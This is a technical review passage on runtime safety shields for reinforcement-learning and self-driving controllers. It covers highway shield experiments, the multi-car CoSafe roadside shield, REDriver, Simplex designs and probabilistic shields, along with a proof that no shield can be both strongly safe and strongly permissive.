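The intervention rates fit this account. SuperSafe changed 14.7% of Base's decisions at one decision per second and 14.6% at two. Both figures correspond to about 15 seconds of a 100-second run, which is roughly how long the vehicle ahead would need to get 200 m away, after which the shield would not need to intervene.

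Unshielded Base does the same, but takes longer to lose sight of the traffic. It drove 0.97 km, about two thirds of the 1.47 km that the best shielded cars covered. The organisers had planned 40-second runs, but Bombarda and colleagues extended them to 100 seconds after seeing Base's driving deteriorate over time.

SuperSafe changed the fewest decisions of the three rule sets but reduced performance by far the most. Faster changed the most decisions, 40.3% at one decision per second, yet the car went further than it did without a shield. Ranking these shields by intervention rate would therefore give the wrong order for their effect on performance.

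### Rules that order the car to speed up

Faster raised Base's distance by 48%, from 0.97 to 1.44 km, because its second rule makes the car speed up when it has plenty of room. That keeps the vehicle ahead within view, so Base rarely slows to a halt. The gain does not come from safety enforcement, since Slower has the same braking rule without the speed-up rule and reduced the distance to 0.89 km, 0.55 km less than Faster.

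A designer could add the same rule to a car with no shield, or train a better agent. Comparing Slower with the unshielded agent therefore isolates the safety rule's performance cost, while a comparison using Faster also includes the benefit of correcting the agent's poor driving.

Faulty observations are also more dangerous when a shield can order the car to accelerate. Braking on a faulty observation usually just loses time, but accelerating on one can drive the car into an obstacle. Acceleration is sometimes the safe choice, though. The proof by Prebet and colleagues also covers a car with another one catching up from behind, where the fallback is to accelerate.

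KeepRight combines all these rules on a three-lane road. At one decision per second, unshielded Base crashed in 4 of 50 runs and covered 1.97 km on average. With KeepRight, it had no crashes and averaged 2.01 km. Crashes shorten runs, so Base's unshielded average distance understates its driving speed. KeepRight slowed crash-free driving by at most about 6%, a limit that assumes the four failed runs covered almost nothing and the other 46 averaged 2.14 km.

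The shield also reduced the distance Base drove in the right-hand lane from 1.79 to 1.34 km, even though one of the shield's rules moves the car into that lane. Bombarda and colleagues explain that Base had learned to prefer the right-hand lane, while the shield moves right only when the lane is completely free. KeepRight replaced nearly half of the agent's decisions, probably including some moves to the right in traffic. At two decisions per second, the distance fell less, from 1.58 to 1.49 km.

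### Deciding twice a second

Doubling the decision rate almost eliminated the distance lost to Slower. Base lost 80 m per run at one decision per second (from 0.97 to 0.89 km) but only 10 m at two (from 0.99 to 0.98 km). The share of decisions that the shield changed fell from 21.1% to 15.5%.

The faster decision rate helped with RSS because its formula uses the time between decisions as the car's response time. Halving that time cuts the safe distance at 20 m/s from 45 to 21.25 m, so the car can follow much more closely before the shield makes it brake. For SuperSafe, the same change reduces the required gap only from 245 to 201 m. That is still farther than the car can see, so the faster rate did not help.

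The runs varied a good deal, with standard deviations of 90 to 170 m. The loss of 80 m is about three times its standard error and unlikely to be chance, but the loss of 10 m is indistinguishable from zero. The 70 m improvement between them is a little under two standard errors. Faster decisions seem to help, and the formula is a good reason to believe they do, but 50 runs per combination are too few to measure the effect precisely.

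*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shields that allow for delayed observations, simulates a shielded car and another car approaching the same crossing. The shield receives the other car's position late, so it has to prevent a collision however the other car may have braked or accelerated in the meantime. The longer the delay, the longer the shield interfered with the driving.

Deciding more often takes more computing, but Bombarda and colleagues' shields finished each decision before the next was due. The Slower shield added 2.23 seconds of computing per run at one decision per second and 4.88 seconds at two, or 22 to 24 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary computer. Under the formula, an extra delay of 24 milliseconds at 20 m/s lengthens the safe distance by about 1.2 m, while deciding twice as often shortens it by about 24 m.

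Without a shield, Base was no safer when it made decisions more often. On the three-lane road, it crashed in 6 of 50 runs at two decisions per second, compared with 4 at one per second. An agent that makes poor choices makes more of them at the faster rate. With a shield, the shorter response time can allow a shorter gap between cars.

### The same rule with a reckless driver

Across all 24 combinations, the unshielded agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs and the shielded agents in 1 of 800. Adversarial crashed in all 200 of its unshielded runs. Base had the other 10 unshielded crashes, all on the three-lane road.

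On the single-lane road, Adversarial hit the vehicle ahead after about 80 m without a shield. With SuperSafe, it covered 1.34 km, almost 17 times as far as Base did with the same shield. SuperSafe brought the more timid Base to a stop but only slowed Adversarial, which always tries to speed up. Whenever the vehicle ahead was out of view and the shield became inactive, Adversarial sped up until it had caught up again.

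Adversarial still travelled 130 m less with SuperSafe than with Slower, a loss of about 9%. SuperSafe keeps the car further behind the traffic by roughly the same distance. If the longer gap explains the loss, the car loses this distance only once, while the gap opens up, and then moves at the speed of the traffic. Over an hour of driving at the same speed, 130 m would be about 0.25% of the distance. The longer gap would still reduce the number of cars the lane could carry for as long as the traffic lasted.

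The Slower shield changed exactly 51 of the Adversarial agent's 100 decisions in every run. They probably alternated, with the shield braking one second and the agent accelerating the next. A passenger would find this very unpleasant, but the distance figures do not reflect that discomfort.

### Braking or taking the next-best action

Prebet and colleagues tested two ways of handling an action that fails the safety check. One version of their shield, VeriPhy, replaces the action with braking. The other, Justified Speculative Control, takes the action the network ranks highest among those the check allows. The team trained a new network for the single-lane road and ran it 1,000 times in each setting, always starting from a position where braking could still prevent a crash.

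They used two kinds of traffic. In normal traffic, the simulator's standard rules control the car ahead. In hard-braking traffic, the car ahead makes emergency stops, and the network's car can brake only with the minimum force in the specification. The paper and the team's presentation slides give these results:

| | No shield | Overwrite with braking | Next-best allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|
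| Normal traffic: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Normal traffic: runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard-braking traffic: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Hard-braking traffic: runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In normal traffic, where there were again no crashes to prevent, overwriting with braking reduced the reward by 5%, while taking the next-best action did not reduce it. The next-best-action version carried on at constant speed in 6.3% of its decisions, while the braking version never did. This matches the gaps calculated above. When the car is between 20 and 45 m behind another at 20 m/s, the check blocks "speed up" but allows "carry on", so the braking version brakes and the next-best-action version keeps its speed.

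The fallback may not explain the whole difference. The second version runs its check only while the car is in a state from which the proof guarantees a safe stop. If the simulator pushes the car outside those states, the network's action goes unchecked. Even a slow car earns most of the available reward, so a 5% loss of reward may correspond to a larger loss of speed.

In hard-braking traffic, both versions prevented every crash and tripled the reward. Their rewards were identical, probably because a choice of fallback helps only when more than one action is safe, and braking is the only safe response to an emergency stop close ahead.

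The shield of Tran and colleagues also checks the agent's actions from highest-ranked to lowest and allows the first one in which it finds no danger. In the team's tests with several agents on one-lane and three-lane highways, the shield prevented collisions with only minor losses in driving efficiency. One would expect such small losses from a permissive rule with a fallback that changes the agent's plan as little as possible.

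### Where the simulator departs from the specification

Prebet and colleagues had to train their own network because the supplied agents did not act as the specification described. In the specification, "slow down" always reduces the car's speed. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. As a result, "slow down" can make a car accelerate, and "speed up" can make it brake. For example, if a car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "slow down" sets the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates.

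This affects any shield whose fallback is the simulator's "slow down" action. Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied agents, so their shield's order to slow down could occasionally have made the car speed up for a moment. This can't have done much harm there, since there was only one crash in 800 shielded runs. But a proof that assumes real braking does not apply to a car with these controls.

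The simulated traffic is also gentler than the specification requires the car to handle. The specification allows the car ahead to brake with full force at any time, but the simulator controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which rarely makes them brake hard. The network therefore had little chance to learn about emergency stops, which is why it finished 1,000 normal runs without a crash but crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs with hard braking.

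A shield's measured effect on performance thus depends on the traffic used in the test. A test in normal traffic shows a 5% loss in performance and no benefit. In hard-braking traffic, the same shield, with the same network and rule, turns near-certain failure into complete success. Real roads lie somewhere between the two, and neither test measures how often the car ahead will make an emergency stop.

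The crash-free runs overstated the network's safety, even in normal traffic. The team used a verification tool to search every two-car situation the specification allows and found 14,917 groups of situations in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations that started from examples of these produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented all 538. The standard test runs missed these crashes, apparently because the simulator starts from only a small part of the possible situations.

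Training the network on harder traffic did not adequately replace the shield. The team trained a second, smaller network in traffic where each car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at every decision. It completed 1,000 hard-braking runs without a crash and earned a reward of 16.08, slightly less than the shielded first network's 16.47, even though its car had stronger brakes in this test. But the verification tool then found situations that led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 in hard-braking traffic.

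In 221 of those simulations, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in time steps, and when the steps are too coarse, two cars can overlap that would not have touched in continuous motion. When the researchers simulated one such case with 100 steps per second instead of 10, the crash disappeared. They attribute the mismatches in this case study to the simulator but accept that in other projects the model could be wrong instead.

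Gentle traffic makes permissive rules, more than strict ones, look safer than they are. Suppose a car drives at 25 m/s behind another at 22 m/s. The gap closes at 3 m/s, so a rule that intervenes when the time to collision falls to two seconds lets the gap shrink to 6 m, whereas RSS requires about 69 m. If the front car holds its speed, 6 m is enough, because the rear car can brake to 22 m/s at 5 m/s² while closing the gap by less than a metre. If the front car instead makes an emergency stop at the same deceleration, it travels about 48 m. The rear car, reacting one second later, needs 87.5 m to stop but has only 54 m, so it hits the front car.

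## Shields on complete self-driving software, where cars can stop and stay stopped

The highway agents in the last two sections chose among five actions. Complete self-driving software plans a whole path, often from camera images, and must take a car through junctions and merges to a destination. A shield on such software can prevent a car from finishing its journey, because two cars that brake for each other may both stay stopped.

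CoSafe, a shield that monitors several cars at once from the roadside, mostly avoids this. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulation with seven driving systems. The systems' driving scores, which combine progress with a penalty for violations, rose by 70.03% on average, and safety violations fell by 87.80%. With the shield, five systems covered more of their routes and two covered less.

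### Two cars that each brake safely

Suppose two self-driving cars approach a junction without traffic lights, and their planned paths cross. Each car's shield predicts a collision and brakes, which prevents the crash but leaves each car waiting for the other to clear the way. Neither shield has access to both plans, so neither can work out which car should go first. Someone has to assign the roles so that one car proceeds while the other slows down.

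The same group's earlier shield, *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), handles each car separately. It predicts the next three seconds and takes control if the prediction includes a collision, a missed stop signal or a needless stop. It then drives by a cautious car-following rule until the driving system's own plans look safe again. It can also steer around an obstacle that has stopped the car.

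### How the roadside unit assigns paths

CoSafe runs mainly on a roadside unit, a computer with its own sensors and a radio link to nearby cars. In each cycle, every participating car sends the unit its position, heading, speed and planned path, along with a processed overhead view of its surroundings. The unit merges these views with its own and predicts where all vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next three seconds, using the planned paths for participating cars.

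The unit then checks each participating car for four hazards:

| Hazard | The unit flags a car if |
|---|---|
| Collision | its predicted outline, enlarged by a safety margin, overlaps another road user's at any moment |
| Stop signal | its plan enters the zone of a red light or stop sign without a full stop there |
| Deadlock | it has stood still for no valid reason and is part of a circle of road users waiting for each other |
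| Stalling | it has stood still for no valid reason and is not waiting for anyone |

To find a deadlock, the unit draws an arrow from each stalled car to every road user whose path overlaps its own. At the junction in the example, the arrows between the two cars form a loop. A stopped car's current plan may cover no distance, so the unit uses the path the car had planned just before it stopped.

Next, the unit generates candidate paths for each flagged car by adapting typical manoeuvres, such as turning or changing lane, from a library of expert driving. It discards paths that leave the road or hit traffic it has not flagged. It then gives each remaining path a penalty, which is lower if the path stays close to the car's intended route and away from other vehicles. Braking to a stop is always a candidate, but it has the highest penalty.

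Finally, the unit searches for the best-scoring combination of paths in which no two conflict. When two cars' preferred paths cross, the car that would reach the crossing area first gets priority, and the unit stores this choice for later cycles so that priority doesn't keep switching between them. The search starts from the combination in which every flagged car brakes, and keeps it if it finds no compatible alternative. Flagged cars follow the paths they receive, and all other cars keep to their own plans.

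### Results on 46 routes

The InterDrive benchmark has 46 routes through junctions, merges and lane changes. On each route, two to eight self-driving cars follow overlapping paths among other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. In the main tests, all the self-driving cars on a route ran the same driving system. TCP, UniAD and VAD are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a plan. LMDrive uses a language model, Autoware consists of separate modules, and CoDriving and CoLMDriver already let cars negotiate with each other or share what they observe.

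Route completion is the share of its route that a car covers. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each violation. On a route with several cars, it is the product of their individual scores. The driving score is route completion multiplied by the infraction score.

| Driving system | Driving score, no shield | Driving score, CoSafe | Route completion, no shield | Route completion, CoSafe |
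|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 71.35 | 92.42 | 89.41% | 94.22% |
| UniAD | 35.19 | 79.34 | 87.59% | 91.93% |
| VAD | 30.85 | 81.60 | 96.81% | 91.31% |
| LMDrive | 64.47 | 88.33 | 74.45% | 91.62% |
| CoDriving | 68.04 | 91.79 | 95.34% | 93.41% |
| CoLMDriver | 79.83 | 91.16 | 92.43% | 93.76% |
| Autoware | 42.55 | 78.56 | 44.64% | 82.39% |

The 70% figure is the average of the seven systems' percentage gains, so large gains by the weakest systems raise it. VAD gained 165%, for example, while CoLMDriver gained 14%. The mean score rose from 56 to 86, or by 54%. Route completion rose by 15.96% on average, but most of that came from Autoware and LMDrive, and the other five systems gained less than 1% on average. Autoware was so hesitant that it had 21 deadlocks without a shield. It had 3 with CoSafe, which mainly helped by getting its cars moving.

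With the shield, collisions across all seven systems fell from 371 to 30, missed stop signals from 12 to 0, deadlocks from 56 to 18 and stalls from 53 to 12. The share of violations that were deadlocks or stalls rose from 22% to 50%. When cars on the same route ran different systems, the shield raised the driving score from 55.16 to 83.00 and reduced deadlocks from 6 to 2.

The team also ran ARGUS with the three systems it supports. The table adds up their violations and averages their scores.

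| TCP, UniAD and VAD together | No shield | ARGUS | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 296 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed stop signals | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlocks | 14 | 40 | 8 |
| Stalls | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Route completion | 91.3% | 82.4% | 92.5% |
| Driving score | 45.8 | 65.6 | 84.5 |

ARGUS prevented most collisions but nearly tripled the number of deadlocks, and the cars covered less of their routes. On a benchmark where only one car had the shield, Wang and colleagues had instead found that ARGUS raised TCP's route completion from 51.53% to 72.09% and cut stalls per kilometre by about 75% on average across the three systems. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but a test with one shielded car cannot measure how shielded cars affect each other.

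### What keeps the cars moving

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of CoSafe matter by removing or replacing them one at a time, with TCP as the driving system.

| Version | Route completion | Driving score | Collisions | Deadlocks | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 89.41% | 71.35 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Full CoSafe | 94.22% | 92.42 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No information from the cars' own sensors | 94.84% | 78.42 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
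| No deadlock or stall checks | 87.72% | 84.28 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Each flagged car picks its own best path | 98.69% | 57.25 | 82 | 1 | 0 |
| Cars choose in order of arrival | 98.41% | 82.96 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Conflicting cars brake for random periods | 85.73% | 71.78 | 26 | 8 | 6 |

Without the deadlock and stall checks, the shield prevented as many collisions as it did with them, but there were more than twice as many deadlocks as with no shield. As in the junction problem, the shield stops the cars and nothing in it makes them start again.

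When each flagged car picked its own best path, the cars covered almost all of their routes but collided nearly four times as often as without a shield. Letting cars choose in order of arrival led to far fewer collisions, though there were still 18. Full CoSafe had 2 collisions, and its route completion was about four percentage points lower than that version's. Differences of one or two deadlocks mean little in a test of this size.

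### When a standstill replaces a crash

Most of CoSafe's remaining deadlocks and stalls arose when flagged cars were already too close together for any forward path to resolve the conflict. CoSafe has no candidate paths in reverse, so the search fell back on stopping every flagged car, which prevented an imminent crash but left the cars at a standstill.

VAD shows this most clearly. With CoSafe, its collisions fell from 133 to 6, but its deadlocks rose from 1 to 5 and its route completion fell by 5.5 percentage points. On the simulated highway, a crash ended the run, so preventing crashes made the cars go further. In InterDrive, cars can evidently carry on after a collision, since unshielded VAD had 133 and still covered nearly 97% of its routes, so preventing a crash there can reduce how far a car gets.

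The driving score counts that lost distance but apparently adds no further penalty for stopping. In the lane-change scenarios, unshielded Autoware covered only 27.31% of its routes and still had a perfect infraction score, which gave it a driving score of 27.31. Suppose two cars collide, each gets an infraction score of 0.6, and both then finish. Their driving score is

$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 36$$

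If a shield instead stops both cars permanently halfway along the route, the score is 50. Stopping therefore scores higher than this crash if the cars have completed more than 36% of the route. If they stop earlier, the crash scores higher, even though few passengers would prefer it.

Route completion also doesn't measure delay. A car that waits at a junction for a minute and then finishes gets the same route completion as one that drives straight through. Wang and colleagues don't report travel times or average speeds, so their results don't show how much CoSafe slowed the cars that kept moving.

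### Earlier designs for single cars

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, which applies Sha's architecture to a learned driving network. The trusted backup is a simpler controller that avoids velocities leading to a collision, and a verified switch selects which of the two drives. The team reports that in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the car always stayed safe without sacrificing control performance.

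Switching to the safe controller reduces speed if it stays in control for long. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a wheeled robot kept almost its normal average speed on a path where the safe controller never took over. On a square path, the safe controller took over and the average speed fell. A minimum switching interval of 12.45 seconds kept the safe controller in control for longer.

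A car can also avoid every collision and still fail its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a car on the simulated highway faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget. The car completed 44% of its missions with a shield adapted from Simplex-Drive, the same as with no shield. It completed 73% with a shield that also checked whether the mission was still achievable, even though that shield intervened more often, about 5.4 times per run compared with 1.4 for the adapted Simplex-Drive.

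*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) changes the planned path instead of replacing the driver. It expresses Chinese traffic laws as formulas that measure how close a plan comes to breaking them. If this margin is below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point in the plan where this happens and the variable, such as speed or position, that would increase the margin most. It usually changes only that variable at that point. In one example, a car would cross the stop line as the light turns red, so REDriver moves the car's planned position at the six-second mark back by 7.7 m.

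The team tested REDriver on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in three junction scenarios where Apollo often broke the law. They ran each setting 100 times.

| | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction: lawful runs | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Double-lined junction: travel time | 71.11 s | 44.90 s | 51.90 s |
| Single-direction junction: lawful runs | 18 | 95 | 35 |
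| Single-direction junction: travel time | 57.60 s | 56.13 s | 57.10 s |
| T-junction: lawful runs | 45 | 50 | 43 |
| T-junction: travel time | 64.66 s | 61.70 s | 63.45 s |

At the double-lined junction, Apollo had been hesitating at a green light. The traffic rules require a car to go as well as to stop, so enforcing them with REDriver made Apollo drive on and cut travel time by 37%. As with the speed-up rule that Bombarda and colleagues tested, much of this gain comes from correcting poor driving. At the T-junction, heavy traffic often triggered Apollo's own stop command, which overrides the planned path, so REDriver could change little.

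A higher threshold makes REDriver more cautious, but beyond a certain point the results get worse. Many good plans have a margin of about 1, so a threshold of 1.0 treats them as risky. At the single-direction junction, REDriver changed 2.73% of plans at a threshold of 0.7 and 42.57% at 1.0, where most runs broke the law again.

ARGUS has a similar limit. It normally enlarges the predicted outlines of surrounding vehicles to as much as twice their size, to allow for errors. In a test on ten routes with UniAD, using larger margins for all road users, with vehicle outlines up to three times actual size, lowered route completion from 98.67% to 83.72%. With no enlargement, ARGUS missed a third of the necessary takeovers.

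### What computing time costs in speed

Computing delay lengthens a car's response time, so at a given distance from the vehicle ahead the car has to drive more slowly. A cruise-control shield by Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, shows how much. Its highest safe speed is

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{v_f^2 + 2b(d-s)}$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, $b$ the braking deceleration, $d$ the distance between the vehicles and $s$ the gap that must remain. From this speed, the car can stop with the gap intact even if the vehicle ahead brakes equally hard. The formula has no term for delay. If the car first travels at constant speed for a time $\tau$, the limit becomes

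$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + v_f^2 + 2b(d-s)} - b\tau$$

Short delays lower the limit on the car's speed by about $b\tau$. With $b$ = 6 m/s², each extra tenth of a second lowers it by roughly 0.6 m/s. The next table shows the limits that the second formula gives for the average computing times of several shields, for a car 40 m behind one driving at 50 km/h, with a required gap of 10 m. Without delay, the limit is 23.5 m/s.

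| Shield | Computing time | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| REDriver | under 2.5 ms | under 0.02 m/s |
| Cruise-control shield | 4.67 ms | 0.03 m/s |
| Adapted Simplex-Drive | 12.2 ms | 0.07 m/s |
| CoSafe | 79.72 ms | 0.47 m/s |
| ARGUS monitor | 365 ms | 2.1 m/s |

These times come from different computers and tasks. Nearly all of ARGUS's delay comes from building an overhead view from camera images. With perfect information from the simulator, its monitor needed under 4 ms. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), running two controllers together on a model car and combining their outputs raised computing time from about 80 ms to between 120 and 130 ms.

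Wang and colleagues argue that CoSafe's computing time does not delay the cars. The seven driving systems need between 168.6 and 4,765.6 ms for each plan, and the roadside unit works in parallel with them, so the cars can plan as often as before. But the unit cannot check a plan until the car sends it, so a correction still arrives about 80 ms after the plan, plus the time the messages take.

The team tested longer delays by holding back the unit's messages to cars running TCP. A 250 ms delay lowered route completion only slightly, from 94.22% to 93.45%. At 500 ms, the assigned paths no longer matched the traffic around the cars, so route completion fell to 87.69%, slightly below the 89.41% without a shield. The cars still had fewer collisions at that delay, 6 compared with 21 without the shield.

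## Shields that allow a chosen probability of failure

Designers can choose a tolerated probability of failure, such as 1% per trip, rather than rule out every possible accident. The shield then permits any action that keeps the risk within that limit. In several tests in small simulated worlds, agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than unshielded agents. But no such shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a controller that already meets it, so designers have to accept a weaker guarantee or some unnecessary interference.

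Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shields allowed no risk. In all their tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. Jansen and colleagues added risk thresholds in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). They tested these shields in a simulated warehouse and on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the agent collects dots and avoids ghosts.

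### Calculating the risk of an action

The calculation needs a model of the world called a Markov decision process. It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In an example from Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. If it heads north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell with probability $p$, and the wind pushes it into a building with probability $1-p$. Leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, keeps the model small.

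Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest probability of failure that any behaviour can achieve from there. Suppose an action leads to a harmless cell 95% of the time and otherwise to a cell from which even the safest flying ends in a crash one time in ten. The action's risk is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. A shield with a threshold of 1% allows it, and one with a threshold of 0.1% blocks it. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

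Designers usually count failures over a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without such a limit, tiny risks add up until failure is nearly certain. A machine with an unavoidable 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per step has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 steps, so a shield with no time limit would block almost every action as too risky.

### Why a shield can raise reward

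Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In one task the agent had to cross tilted tiles beside lava, where it had a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of the tilt. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each.

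Both shields kept the agent away from the lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

In another task an opponent patrolled the grid, and the agent had to reach the goal without being caught. The shield's threshold was zero, and its model let the opponent make any move, although the real opponent followed a fixed route. Pranger and Könighofer found that the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, and its reward stayed low.

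A threshold of zero did no visible harm here because each step of a detour lowered the score by only 0.01 points. Getting caught instead of reaching the goal lowered it by 2 points, as much as 200 extra steps.

Shields can speed up learning because an agent that rarely fails spends more of its training on the task. This helps most when rewards are rare. If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent that keeps crashing on the way learns little about how to get there. In a test by Koenighofer and colleagues that included a hostile second drone, the unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded agent needed a fraction of the training time and never crashed.

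A strict threshold reduces reward when the best route carries some risk. Koenighofer and colleagues showed this with a drone that had to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would displace it. They limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, 3 or 5%:

| Shield | Route the drone learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | lower than with a 3% or 5% limit |
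| 3% or 5% limit | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | highest, and learned fastest |
| 0% limit | longest, all the way around a building | lower than with a 3% or 5% limit |

The stricter the limit, the fewer times the drone crashed during training. Tolerating a small risk was enough to let the drone fly through the gap between the buildings, and the shield still kept it from flying too close to them.

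Shields can also slow learning. An agent sometimes needs to experience bad outcomes to understand its task, and a strict shield may stop it from discovering a good route. The agent may also learn the wrong effects of its actions if the shield replaces them after they are chosen. For example, if the agent chooses to speed up and the shield brakes, the agent may learn to associate speeding up with the results of braking. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the machine carried out.

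Much of the extra reward in these tests came from avoiding accidents, for which the agents lost points. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) leaves that penalty out of its reported rewards, so they show how much other reward an agent gives up for safety. In one task, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of accidents. Without a shield, it earned 9.57 points and had an accident in 40.1% of runs. With the paper's standard shield, it took the safe road and had no accidents, but its reward fell by almost half, to 5.12 points.

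### Two shortcuts and a limit of 1%

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole trip. Suppose a delivery robot may crash on at most 1% of its trips. Its route offers two shortcuts, one after the other, and each carries a 0.8% risk of a crash. The ordinary route carries none. Either shortcut alone is within the limit, but a robot that takes both crashes with probability

$$1 - 0.992^2 \approx 1.6\%$$

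A shield that checks each step separately allows both shortcuts. At the first, it calculates a risk of 0.8%, because the formula assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards. At the second, it calculates 0.8% again, because it no longer counts the risk the robot has already survived. Ten such shortcuts in a row would carry a total risk of 7.7%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5%, so that two risky steps can't exceed 1%, blocks both shortcuts. A worst-case shield blocks the first one, since the robot might go on to take the second as well. If the first saves ten minutes and the second saves one, the robot loses nine minutes for no good reason. A shield that keeps a record of the risk already taken avoids this:

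| Shield | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each step, 1% threshold | allowed | allowed | 1.6% |
| Checks each step, 0.5% threshold | blocked | blocked | 0% |
| Assumes the worst about later steps | blocked | allowed | 0.8% |
| Records the risk already taken | allowed | allowed only if the robot skipped the first | 0.8% |

Koenighofer and colleagues discuss a similar example and still prefer to check each step separately, because a shield with a record forbids actions on account of dangers the agent has already escaped. A robot that has survived the first shortcut is in the same position as one that took the ordinary route, yet the shield allows only the robot that took the ordinary route to take the second shortcut. They accept that checking each step separately can break the overall limit. A shield that must guarantee a limit on crashes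 per trip therefore needs the record.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Recording past risk works for the robot because both shortcuts lie on the same route. It isn't enough when the machine will face one of several dangers at random, because the shield then observes only one of the possible sequences of events.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this problem has no complete solution. They consider two guarantees:

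- **Strong safety:** with the shield in place, every controller stays within the tolerated probability of failure, however reckless it is.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes the actions of a controller that stays within the limit by itself.

A classical shield, which tolerates no risk, offers both. But for every limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a world with only five states in which no shield can offer both.

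The proof is short. Take a limit of 50%, and suppose that a coin toss sends a machine left or right. On each side, it can take a safe action or a fatal one. Consider three controllers:

| Controller | Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fatal | safe | 50% |
| B | safe | fatal | 50% |
| C | fatal | fatal | 100% |

A and B stay within the limit, but C exceeds it. Suppose the coin sends the machine left and the controller chooses the fatal action. The run so far is consistent with both A and C. A strongly permissive shield has to allow the action, because blocking it would interfere with A. It also has to allow the fatal action on the right, because blocking it there would interfere with B. The shield therefore never blocks C, even though C fails every time.

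To tell A from C, the shield would need information about what the controller would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Engineers would have to analyse the whole controller in advance to supply it, and shields are meant to make that analysis unnecessary. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to other limits by adding a random step before the coin toss.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

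Since designers can't have both guarantees in full, they can keep one and weaken the other.

An **optimistic shield** assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in every course of events that did not occur. It keeps a running total, which Heck and colleagues call the incurred risk:

$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr)$$

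Here $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability of failure from the state at step $k$, and $Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability of failure after the controller's choice $d_k$. The difference is the risk added by that choice. Weighting it by $\Pr(h_k)$, the probability of reaching that point, makes choices in unlikely situations count less. The shield allows a choice as long as the weighted total of these added risks stays within the limit minus any risk unavoidable from the start.

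This shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. Any single run it allows could have come from a controller that respects the limit, but the shielded controller as a whole may exceed it. The shield correctly allows the first shortcut, which brings the total to 0.8%, and blocks the second, which would bring it to 1.6%. In the coin example, each fatal action adds 50%, which is just within the limit, so the shield lets C through.

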